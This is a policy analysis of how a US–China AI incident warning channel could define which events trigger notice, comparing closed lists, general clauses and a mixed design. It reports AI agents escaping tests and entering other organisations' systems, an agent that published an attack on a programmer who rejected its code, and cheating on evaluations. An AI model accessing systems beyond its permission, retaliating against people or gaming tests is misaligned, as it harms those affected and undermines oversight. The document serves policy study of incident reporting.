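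The channel remained a plan for some time after the summit. On 3 October, Brown (2026) wrote in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Washington was still going to propose the system. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would cover model testing and warnings about serious incidents, and that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The AI agreement that Bessent reported from that meeting was about keeping humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still gave November as the date of the dialogue. It is unclear whether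 officials held it on time, and there seems to be no public account of what they decided.

EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do after a warning. On timing, Bessent had said only that each side should be able to notify the other swiftly.

Who operates the channel could matter a great deal. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials schedule their meetings in advance, but an AI emergency may start at any hour. If the trade talks collapsed over tariffs, the warning channel might collapse with them. The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News'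 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A duty officer may therefore eventually have two lines to choose from, and would need instructions on which to use.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how notification across a border can be delayed when nobody has agreed on what should trigger it. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.) OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. According to Fischer and Presta, the company took a month to tell the Australian government, did so through a general public inbox, and later apologised, admitting that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation.

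OpenAI may have had an honest reason to wait, because a company that reports too early can alarm a government over nothing and then have to correct itself. A trigger could address this by counting the deadline from discovery and allowing an incomplete first report.

It is less obvious that the breach should have met such a trigger. Health statistics hardly affect national security if no patient records have leaked, so under Bessent's wording of 20 September an honest official could have decided that no warning was required. But the breach also showed that the model could get into closed government systems without anyone intending it to, and the next system might hold more sensitive data.

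If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would presumably have told Washington before Beijing, and it might have told neither. Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires American companies to report breakouts, so the US government might not have known for a month. A promise to warn China within 24 hours would do little good if the 24 hours began only when an American official heard the news. In another case, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. A duty for states to notify each other therefore needs a domestic duty for companies to report incidents to their own governments.

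During that month, the ministry's staff might have found the intruder and traced it to American computers. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack.

### Two drafts and three events

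If the two governments decided to write a trigger, a closed list might read:

> Each party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that (a) someone has copied, without permission, the weights of a model developed in its territory with more than 10^25 computing operations; or (b) an AI agent operated from its territory has entered, without permission, a computer system of the other party's government or of a supplier of electricity, water, health care, transport, communications or payments in the other party's territory. No other event requires notice.

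A general clause might read:

> Each party shall promptly notify the other of any serious incident involving an AI system under its jurisdiction that could harm the other party or lead it to suspect a hostile act.

In one hypothetical case, thieves copy the weights of an unreleased American model and the developer can't tell who they are. In a second, a Chinese company's agent escapes from a test and spends two days in the control network of an American electricity supplier, without switching anything off. In a third, a translation system on American patrol ships starts turning routine radio messages to Chinese vessels into threats, and a technician doesn't notice for three days.

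| Event | Is it on the list? | Does the general clause cover it? | Could the other side detect it? | What would the notifier lose by reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Yes | Arguably | Almost never | Its reputation for security, and its rival learns that a copy is loose |
| Agent in the electricity network | Yes | Almost certainly | Probably, but not that it was an accident | A hacking method, and perhaps compensation |
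| Translation failure | No | Yes | It hears the threats but doesn't know the cause | The secret that its patrol ships rely on a faulty system |

Under the general clause, an American official could argue that the theft harms only the developer until somebody uses the model against China. The list rules out this argument, but the Americans probably still wouldn't send a notice, because a theft is easy to hide and a notice would reveal to a rival that a powerful model might be for sale. They might also suspect that China was behind the theft, in which case a notice would alert the thief. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to shared risks, such as theft by third parties, and deal elsewhere with hostile acts that one government attributes to the other. But a developer will rarely know within 24 hours who stole its model, so an exception for suspected state theft would let the notifier stay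 silent until the investigation ended.

Both drafts cover the agent in the electricity network, and China has a strong reason to report it. The supplier has its own logs, and American investigators might trace the intruder to China without being able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. According to AsiaOne, Bessent already complains about "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, so Washington might well assume the attack was deliberate.

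The United States would also have to believe China, since a government whose spies had been caught could blame a runaway agent too. A notice is much better evidence of an accident if it arrives before the victim finds the intruder, which is a good argument for a fixed deadline. The list has one and the clause does not. The agent's logs would be even better evidence, but they would show how it got in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, but the most convincing logs are likely to be sensitive.

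The list doesn't cover the translation failure. Its drafters could add an entry for faulty translation at sea, but they would probably think of it only after the first case. The general clause covers the failure, because a threat over the radio could make a captain suspect a hostile act. However, the United States would want to explain the mistake before a Chinese ship opened fire, so it would probably send a warning under either draft.

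In spring 2026, American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had falsely suggested that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) attributes the false claim to a chatbot's mistake. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the report and found that AI had written at least part of it.

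The list wouldn't require the United States to report this incident to China. The general clause arguably would, since an armed boarding could have harmed the crew. But once the officers had called off the operation, there was no immediate danger to warn anyone about, and notifying China would have meant admitting that the United States had nearly seized a ship because of a chatbot. The United States could easily have decided that the incident wasn't "serious". The general clause covers more unexpected events than the list does, but a government would very much like to hide some of them.

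### The case for leaving the channel undefined

The September announcements are looser than either draft because they promise a way to send warnings without creating a duty to send them. One advantage is speed. The White House announced that both governments had agreed to a channel five days after Bessent publicly described his proposal, while the 1986 nuclear convention took four months, which was fast for a treaty. Another is that governments can use an undefined channel to send a message about a translation error or a mistaken boarding without first working out whether the wording of an agreement covers it.

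The channel's looseness may also have made agreement possible. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An administration that dislikes AI rules may find a voluntary phone line easier to accept than even a short list between two countries, though such a list would hardly be global regulation.

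The main disadvantage is that silence is blameless. If China discovered that the United States had kept quiet about a stolen model, it could call this unfriendly, but it couldn't say that the Americans had broken an agreement. The earlier example of a self-interested notifier shows how much this could matter. Reporting cost that notifier $10 million, and exposure would have cost it $50 million. Suppose that $20 million of the $50 million is the suspicion that any hidden incident would cause, and the other $30 million is the price of having broken a promise. Suppose also that under a general clause the other side can prove a breach only half the time:

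| Arrangement | Cost if the other side discovers the incident | The notifier reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined channel | $20 million | 50% |
| General clause | $35 million | 29% |
| List, for a listed event | $50 million | 20% |
| List, for an unlisted event | $20 million | 50% |

If a government expected a 60% chance of discovery for the agent in the electricity network, it would report the incident under every arrangement. If it expected a 5% chance for the stolen weights, it would not report the theft under any of them. A duty to report changes the decision only for events between these two. For example, if an agent spent an hour in a hospital's booking system and the government expected a 30% chance of discovery, it would report the incident under the clause or the list but not through the undefined channel.

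Waiting for a better text also means losing warnings in the meantime. Suppose three incidents a year deserve a warning, and a channel with no defined trigger produces one in 40% of cases. A list of triggers would raise this to 60% but take two years to negotiate. Without any channel during those two years, the two countries would lose 2.4 warnings, and the list would then need four years to make up the loss. They can avoid this by using the channel while they negotiate the trigger. But once they have a channel, neither government may feel much pressure to finish negotiating. The gaps in the 1971 rule on missile launches lasted 17 years.

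The Chinese side may still intend to define the channel. In early October, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the November talks settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to. It also called for the two countries to agree on what counts as a "major risk", because otherwise they would have no basis for working together. This is much closer to a rule than anything Bessent has described in public, although a commentary isn't a negotiating position. According to the same piece, someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the details would come in November. The missing trigger may therefore be due more to haste than to deliberate vagueness.

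### Talking before a crisis

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, as the September summit ended. The institute said the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. Karson and Koh likewise want the two sides to keep their channel working through regular exchanges outside emergencies.

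Regular contact would help whatever the trigger. It tests whether messages reach the right people, since some don't, as with Norway's 1995 notice about a research rocket. It also makes reporting easier, because one notice among fifty in a year looks less like an admission of fault. Monthly talks about minor incidents would also supply the agreed examples that a vague trigger needs. 玉渊谭天 similarly argues that without notifications the two countries can't build up a record of cases, and so can't learn how the risks are changing.

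Regular talks between the US and China on AI are hard to sustain. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it didn't continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Even so, China suspended the maritime meetings in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

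An essay in China-US Focus expresses doubt that a hotline for AI incidents would be much use, given how earlier crisis lines between the two countries have worked. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. A notification requires less of the recipient than a call, because the sender can deliver it even when the other government refuses to talk, though somebody there still has to read it.

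## Combining a list with a general clause

The United States and China could list some events that always require a notice and add a general clause for the rest, as the health regulations combine four diseases with four questions. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed design of this kind for AI. The design is a proposed reference for governments and companies and has no legal force.

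### Eight questions and three outcomes

Whoever detects an incident answers eight questions in order until they reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident calls for an international response, "alert" means other countries receive information or support, and "discard" means no international action follows.

| Question | Effect of the answer | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | A confident "no" discards the incident, while a doubtful one keeps it under investigation | Standard |
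| 2. Does the framework cover this field of use? | It excludes no field, so every incident goes on | Rule |
| 3. Has one of three listed dangers arisen? | "Yes" escalates at once | List with standards in its entries |
| 4. Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? | "Yes" means judging their harm together | Rule for "recent", standard for "root cause" |
| 5. Has it done severe harm in one of ten categories? | "Yes" escalates | Closed list of categories, with a partly numerical scale of severity |
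| 6. Does its spread call for action by other countries? | "Yes" escalates, and some lesser spread leads to an alert | Rule for confirmed harm in two countries, otherwise a standard |
| 7. Has it done irreversible harm that matters abroad? | "Yes" escalates | Standard |
| 8. Was it a near miss that could recur elsewhere? | "Yes" leads to an alert and "no" discards the incident | Standard |

The three listed dangers are:

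- a model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that could give significant help to people who misuse it, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained;
- a developer has no confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system.

Each of these entries can apply even if no one has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues think a danger belongs on this list if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. For example, a developer whose model is stolen knows about the theft but can't see what the thief does next. Applying the entries still takes judgment, because a developer that has not fully tested a stolen model may not know how much it would help a criminal.

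Under the question about root causes, two incidents count together if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, and occur within about 30 days of each other. The limit is 60 days if people used different systems in a similar way, and 90 days if different models behaved similarly. Only a body that receives reports from several developers could apply the last two limits reliably.

The rule for the question about spread seems too broad. It escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, regardless of severity, so a chatbot that cost one customer in France and another in Spain ten euros each would require an international response.

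### Ten test incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten real or alleged incidents:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Chatbots reportedly worsened users' mental health, in some cases fatally | Escalate | Irreversible harm spreading across borders |
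| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Security researchers got into a poorly protected database of AI agents' accounts | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Near miss |
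| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| The Israeli army reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |

All five escalations came from the later questions, so a trigger consisting only of the list of immediate dangers would have missed them. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents partly to test difficult cases, so this doesn't mean that most AI emergencies are unlisted. The list would have worked in one variation, in which an AI model had definitely helped the ricin plotters.

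The test discarded this incident for being military, although the framework excludes no field of use. Gomez and colleagues gave it the highest severity rating of the ten and suggest that such cases could at least be referred to another body. Two states that wanted to warn each other about faulty military AI would need to agree explicitly on whether military incidents are covered.

### An agent that attacked a programmer

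The programmer's case shows how much the wording matters. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias and "gatekeeping". The agent's operator and underlying model remained unidentified.

AI clearly caused the incident, and the framework excludes no field, so the assessors moved on to the list of dangers. They decided that the developer could still intervene and so had not lost control. They found no earlier incidents with the same root cause. The harm was to one person's reputation, and they rated it at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale where severe harm starts at level 4. The harm was not spreading abroad, and the part that was irreversible had no consequences abroad. They finally chose an alert because similar retaliation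 by many agents could do severe harm.

Two of these answers are doubtful. One question on the list is whether the developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to intervene, and it is hard to see who could have confirmed this when nobody knew which developer's model it was. An assessor who took that word seriously would escalate. The near-miss question is about severe harm that was closely averted, but the agent had published its post and no more serious harm had been about to happen. An assessor who read that question literally would discard the incident. Careful people could therefore reach any of the three outcomes. The choice made little difference in this case, but assessors would use the same wording to decide whether a developer had lost control of a much more dangerous system.

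*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, says that definitions are least developed for loss of control, manipulation and psychological harm. The severity scale was written mainly for tangible damage, and it can't add up moderate harm in several categories. It also gives an image of a child the same score as an image of an adult. Gomez and colleagues, who designed how the scale is used, scored one case inconsistently. Their main discussion says that neither the Grok images nor the harm to mental health reached the threshold of level 4 in any category, but their summary of results gives the mental health case a 4.

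Psychological harm also has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A duty to escalate at that level would never end, but with no duty at all, nobody would be warned when matters got worse. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial regulators, who expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set limit. A government could, for example, make a rule requiring a report if the share of users rose above 0.1%, although it would first need an agreed way to measure the signs.

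Better definitions would not have helped developers report the Russian influence campaign, because it left no signal in their systems. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors found it.

### What a mixed trigger could gain

The table extends the earlier illustration of missed emergencies to a trigger with both a list and a general clause. It uses the same invented rates of withholding (10% under a list, 40% under a general clause) and assumes that 50 of 100 emergencies are unlisted.

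| Trigger | Missed among 50 listed events | Missed among 50 unlisted events | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Clause alone | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Both | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The mixed trigger does better because notifiers have little room to argue about listed events, and the clause still covers the others.

The gain may be smaller, because drafters will probably list the clearest cases, and notifiers would report many of those under a general clause anyway. Suppose that, under the clause alone, notifiers withhold 20% of notices about events that could be listed and 60% of notices about other events. The clause alone still misses 40 emergencies, but the mixed trigger now misses 35, so adding the list prevents five misses instead of 15.

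### Does the list narrow the clause?

The calculation also assumes that adding a list doesn't change how people read the clause. Under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, naming one thing implies that others are excluded. If a treaty names stolen weights and escaped agents, a government could argue that the drafters would have mentioned failures of payment systems if they had wanted them covered. A related maxim, *ejusdem generis*, limits general words that follow a list to things of the same kind. A notifier could use it to argue that the clause covers only other security breaches.

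On the first set of figures, adding the list to the clause increases the total number of missed events if it raises the share of unlisted events that go unreported from 40% to more than 70%. At exactly 70%, the mixed trigger misses five listed and 35 unlisted events, the same total of 40 as the clause alone.

Careful drafting can answer both arguments. Arnold and Llerena say that loss of control and deception should be sufficient to require a report but not necessary. A treaty could apply the same idea like this:

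> A party shall promptly notify the others of any serious incident involving an AI system under its jurisdiction that could harm another party. It shall always notify them within 24 hours if a frontier model's weights are stolen or an AI agent enters another organisation's systems without authorisation. Naming these events does not limit the general duty to them or to similar events.

The general duty comes first, so the list reads as an addition to it. The word "always" stops a notifier from arguing that a particular theft wasn't serious. The 1986 nuclear convention leaves that argument open even for accidents at listed facilities. The last sentence rejects both maxims. Drafters could also list different kinds of events, such as a theft and a failure of payment systems, to make it harder to claim that the clause covers only one kind.

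None of this will help if a duty officer checks the list, finds no match and doesn't report the event. The officer's form should therefore include a question about events that aren't on the list. How a list affects the way officials apply the general clause is an empirical question, and the 70% threshold only shows how large the effect would have to be.

### Breakouts disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's losses of control already suggested that breakouts are no longer rare, and disclosures by other developers allow a wider count. The table covers intrusions disclosed by 10 October 2026. Most of it comes from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) and from Willison (2026), a blogger who keeps a running record of such cases. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) and International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face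 In July* (2026) are the sources for the early activity at Hugging Face. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) is the source for the four additional services.

| Date of incident | Developer | Affected party | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic checked its test records and announced the incidents on 30 July |
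| May | Google | Three unnamed companies | Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| May | OpenAI | Hugging Face and some of its users | Researchers reported the activity in September |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |
| July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
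| July, in the same attack | OpenAI | Four other online services | OpenAI disclosed it in late July |
| Not stated | OpenAI | One website | OpenAI disclosed it in early August |
| Not stated | Meta | One company | The news site The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it on 5 August |

This makes 11 incidents, counting each of Anthropic's and Google's intrusions separately and the July attack once. Developers told the public about only four of them before somebody else had announced the incident or asked about it.

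The total depends on what counts as a breakout. The table leaves out OpenAI's agents' use of public wikis, their disputed activity at RubyGems, and edits and failed intrusion attempts that the Wikimedia Foundation found on its sites. It also leaves out a failed attack on a US Education Department website, apparently by OpenAI's agents, and 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents targeted real people and organisations, but they hadn't escaped, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

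A notifier could treat all 11 incidents the same way, because in each an agent in training or testing entered someone else's system. The earlier break-even test required five decisions a year, so Kaplow's reasoning now favours a rule for breakouts, while unfamiliar events stay under the general clause.

However, the incidents are less independent than they look. As many as eight of the 11 happened in tests run by one contractor, Irregular, whose spokesperson linked Meta's case to a problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. If Irregular has fixed its test environments, breakouts could become much less common. The other three are OpenAI's, and three a year is below the break-even point. But the $2 million assumed for writing a rule is probably too high for a kind of event that everyone has now seen. If the rule cost $1 million, three decisions a year would be enough to break even.

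A count of disclosed cases also can't show how many breakouts occurred. If one breakout in three becomes public, the 11 known cases imply a total of 33. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider collection of agents' misbehaviour, includes two cases that companies shared only anonymously. Google learned of its cases in July but decided they didn't warrant public disclosure, because the model had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised a real company. Under a general clause, an official could give the same explanation for not sending a notice.

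The count also cannot show whether breakouts are becoming more frequent. Anthropic found its April incident only when OpenAI's announcement in July led it to check more than 141,000 test runs, so the many disclosures that summer partly reflect when companies looked. All four developers in the table are American, but that is little evidence that Chinese developers have had no breakouts.

The break-even test counts how often officials would use a rule, and the 11 cases show that they would often use one about breakouts. None of the cases did severe harm, so they don't show that AI emergencies are common. How much such a rule would help prevent disasters depends on whether small breakouts give warning of large ones.

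Gomez and colleagues' framework might discard most of these incidents. Google could still control its model, the harm was slight and there was no near-catastrophe. People had foreseen that developers could lose control of their models. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises on such a scenario in 2025, according to its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Gomez and colleagues' framework also lists loss of control as an immediate danger, but defines it as an inability to stop the system. The developers in these cases could generally stop their systems once they noticed the problem. Only actual incidents showed that an agent can do damage before anyone tries to stop it.

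### Moving events from the clause to the list

Gomez and colleagues expect that their list of immediate dangers will need regular updates, and they point to the annual review of banned practices under the EU's AI Act as a model. A treaty body could similarly review the past year's notices and draft an entry for any type of event that had produced, say, five notices. It would need reports about minor incidents, with enough detail to tell whether two incidents were alike.

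The proposals in Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI would supply much of this information. Kara recommends mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of the more serious cases. Without an investigation, two breakouts that both ended in a stolen password might look alike, even if one resulted from a contractor's mistake and the other from an unknown flaw in the developer's software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already recommended an independent investigation agency in 2024, along with a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

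Three of Kara's other recommendations would make a listed event easier to verify or less costly to report:

- Developers would have to preserve specified data, so that an investigator could still find the logs.
- More reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers would help a victim to show where an intrusion came from.
- A trial "safe harbour" would give some protection to companies that report early and candidly.

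In the earlier example, a self-interested notifier reported only when the chance of exposure was above 20%. If a safe harbour halved what the notifier stood to lose by reporting, the threshold would fall to 10%. Between states, though, an independent investigation would need the consent of the government concerned, which Russia's neighbours never obtained for Mayak.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public would learn about the risks from an event. Good candidates for reporting include information that is unexpected, that reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposes a failure of safety or security. This test suits the general clause because events nobody thought to list are often unexpected. But a developer that privately expects its agents to escape could say that each escape was no surprise. Drafters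 could prevent this by judging whether an event is unexpected against the developer's most recent published safety report.

They also want regulators to have a narrow power to revise what companies must report, because an event may matter less once people understand it. Despite an apparent conflict, this is compatible with Kaplow's reasoning that a familiar event deserves a rule, as long as the rule can require less reporting as well as more. After 50 similar breakouts, for instance, a regulator could replace individual reports of harmless ones with a monthly total and keep the 24-hour deadline for those that reach a hospital or a power station.

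A power to revise the list is harder to arrange between governments, because few would let others expand their duties by majority vote. The parties could agree that a new entry binds everyone except those who object within a fixed period. Under a treaty with only a closed list, a state that objected would have no duty to report that type of event, but a general clause would still require it to report any such event that met the clause's terms.

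### More reports and more discretion

A rule that covered only breakouts would add few reports. Even if all 11 known cases fell between April and July, they would average fewer than three a month, which would hardly burden a foreign ministry.

Near misses could add far more reports, depending on the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes any event that could have caused harm but didn't. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and under this definition a cautious company might report every comparable case. Gomez and colleagues include only near misses that would have been severe and could recur elsewhere. They would also send these out as alerts, so a government receiving one knows it isn't being asked to mobilise. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that combine many events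 and leave out company names, with rapid notice for the few events that need it.

With five emergencies a year, the mixed trigger misses 1.25, compared with 2.75 for the list alone. At the earlier invented costs of $100 million for a missed emergency and $1 million for a needless notice, that saves $150 million a year, so the general clause could generate up to 150 needless notices a year before it cost more than it saved. This assumes that officials read the 150th notice as carefully as the first. If they don't, the clause could cause them to overlook a real emergency on the list, and the limit would be lower.

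The general clause also gives notifiers back some of the discretion that the list took away. It still improves on a closed list, under which they owe nothing for unlisted events. A distrustful state will still object that it can't tell whether its rival is applying the clause honestly, and that the rival may use the clause to demand explanations for every strange event. Negotiators could address the second objection by limiting what a state must disclose in reply. The first objection remains, but only for unlisted events, and it covers fewer events each time the parties add a type of event to the list.

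A notifier might also use the general clause to avoid the list's requirements. It could describe a breakout as an unfamiliar technical fault, for which the sample text requires only "prompt" notice, and take a week to assess it. The treaty can discourage this by requiring notice within 24 hours whenever a listed event is reasonably likely and letting the notifier correct the report later without penalty.
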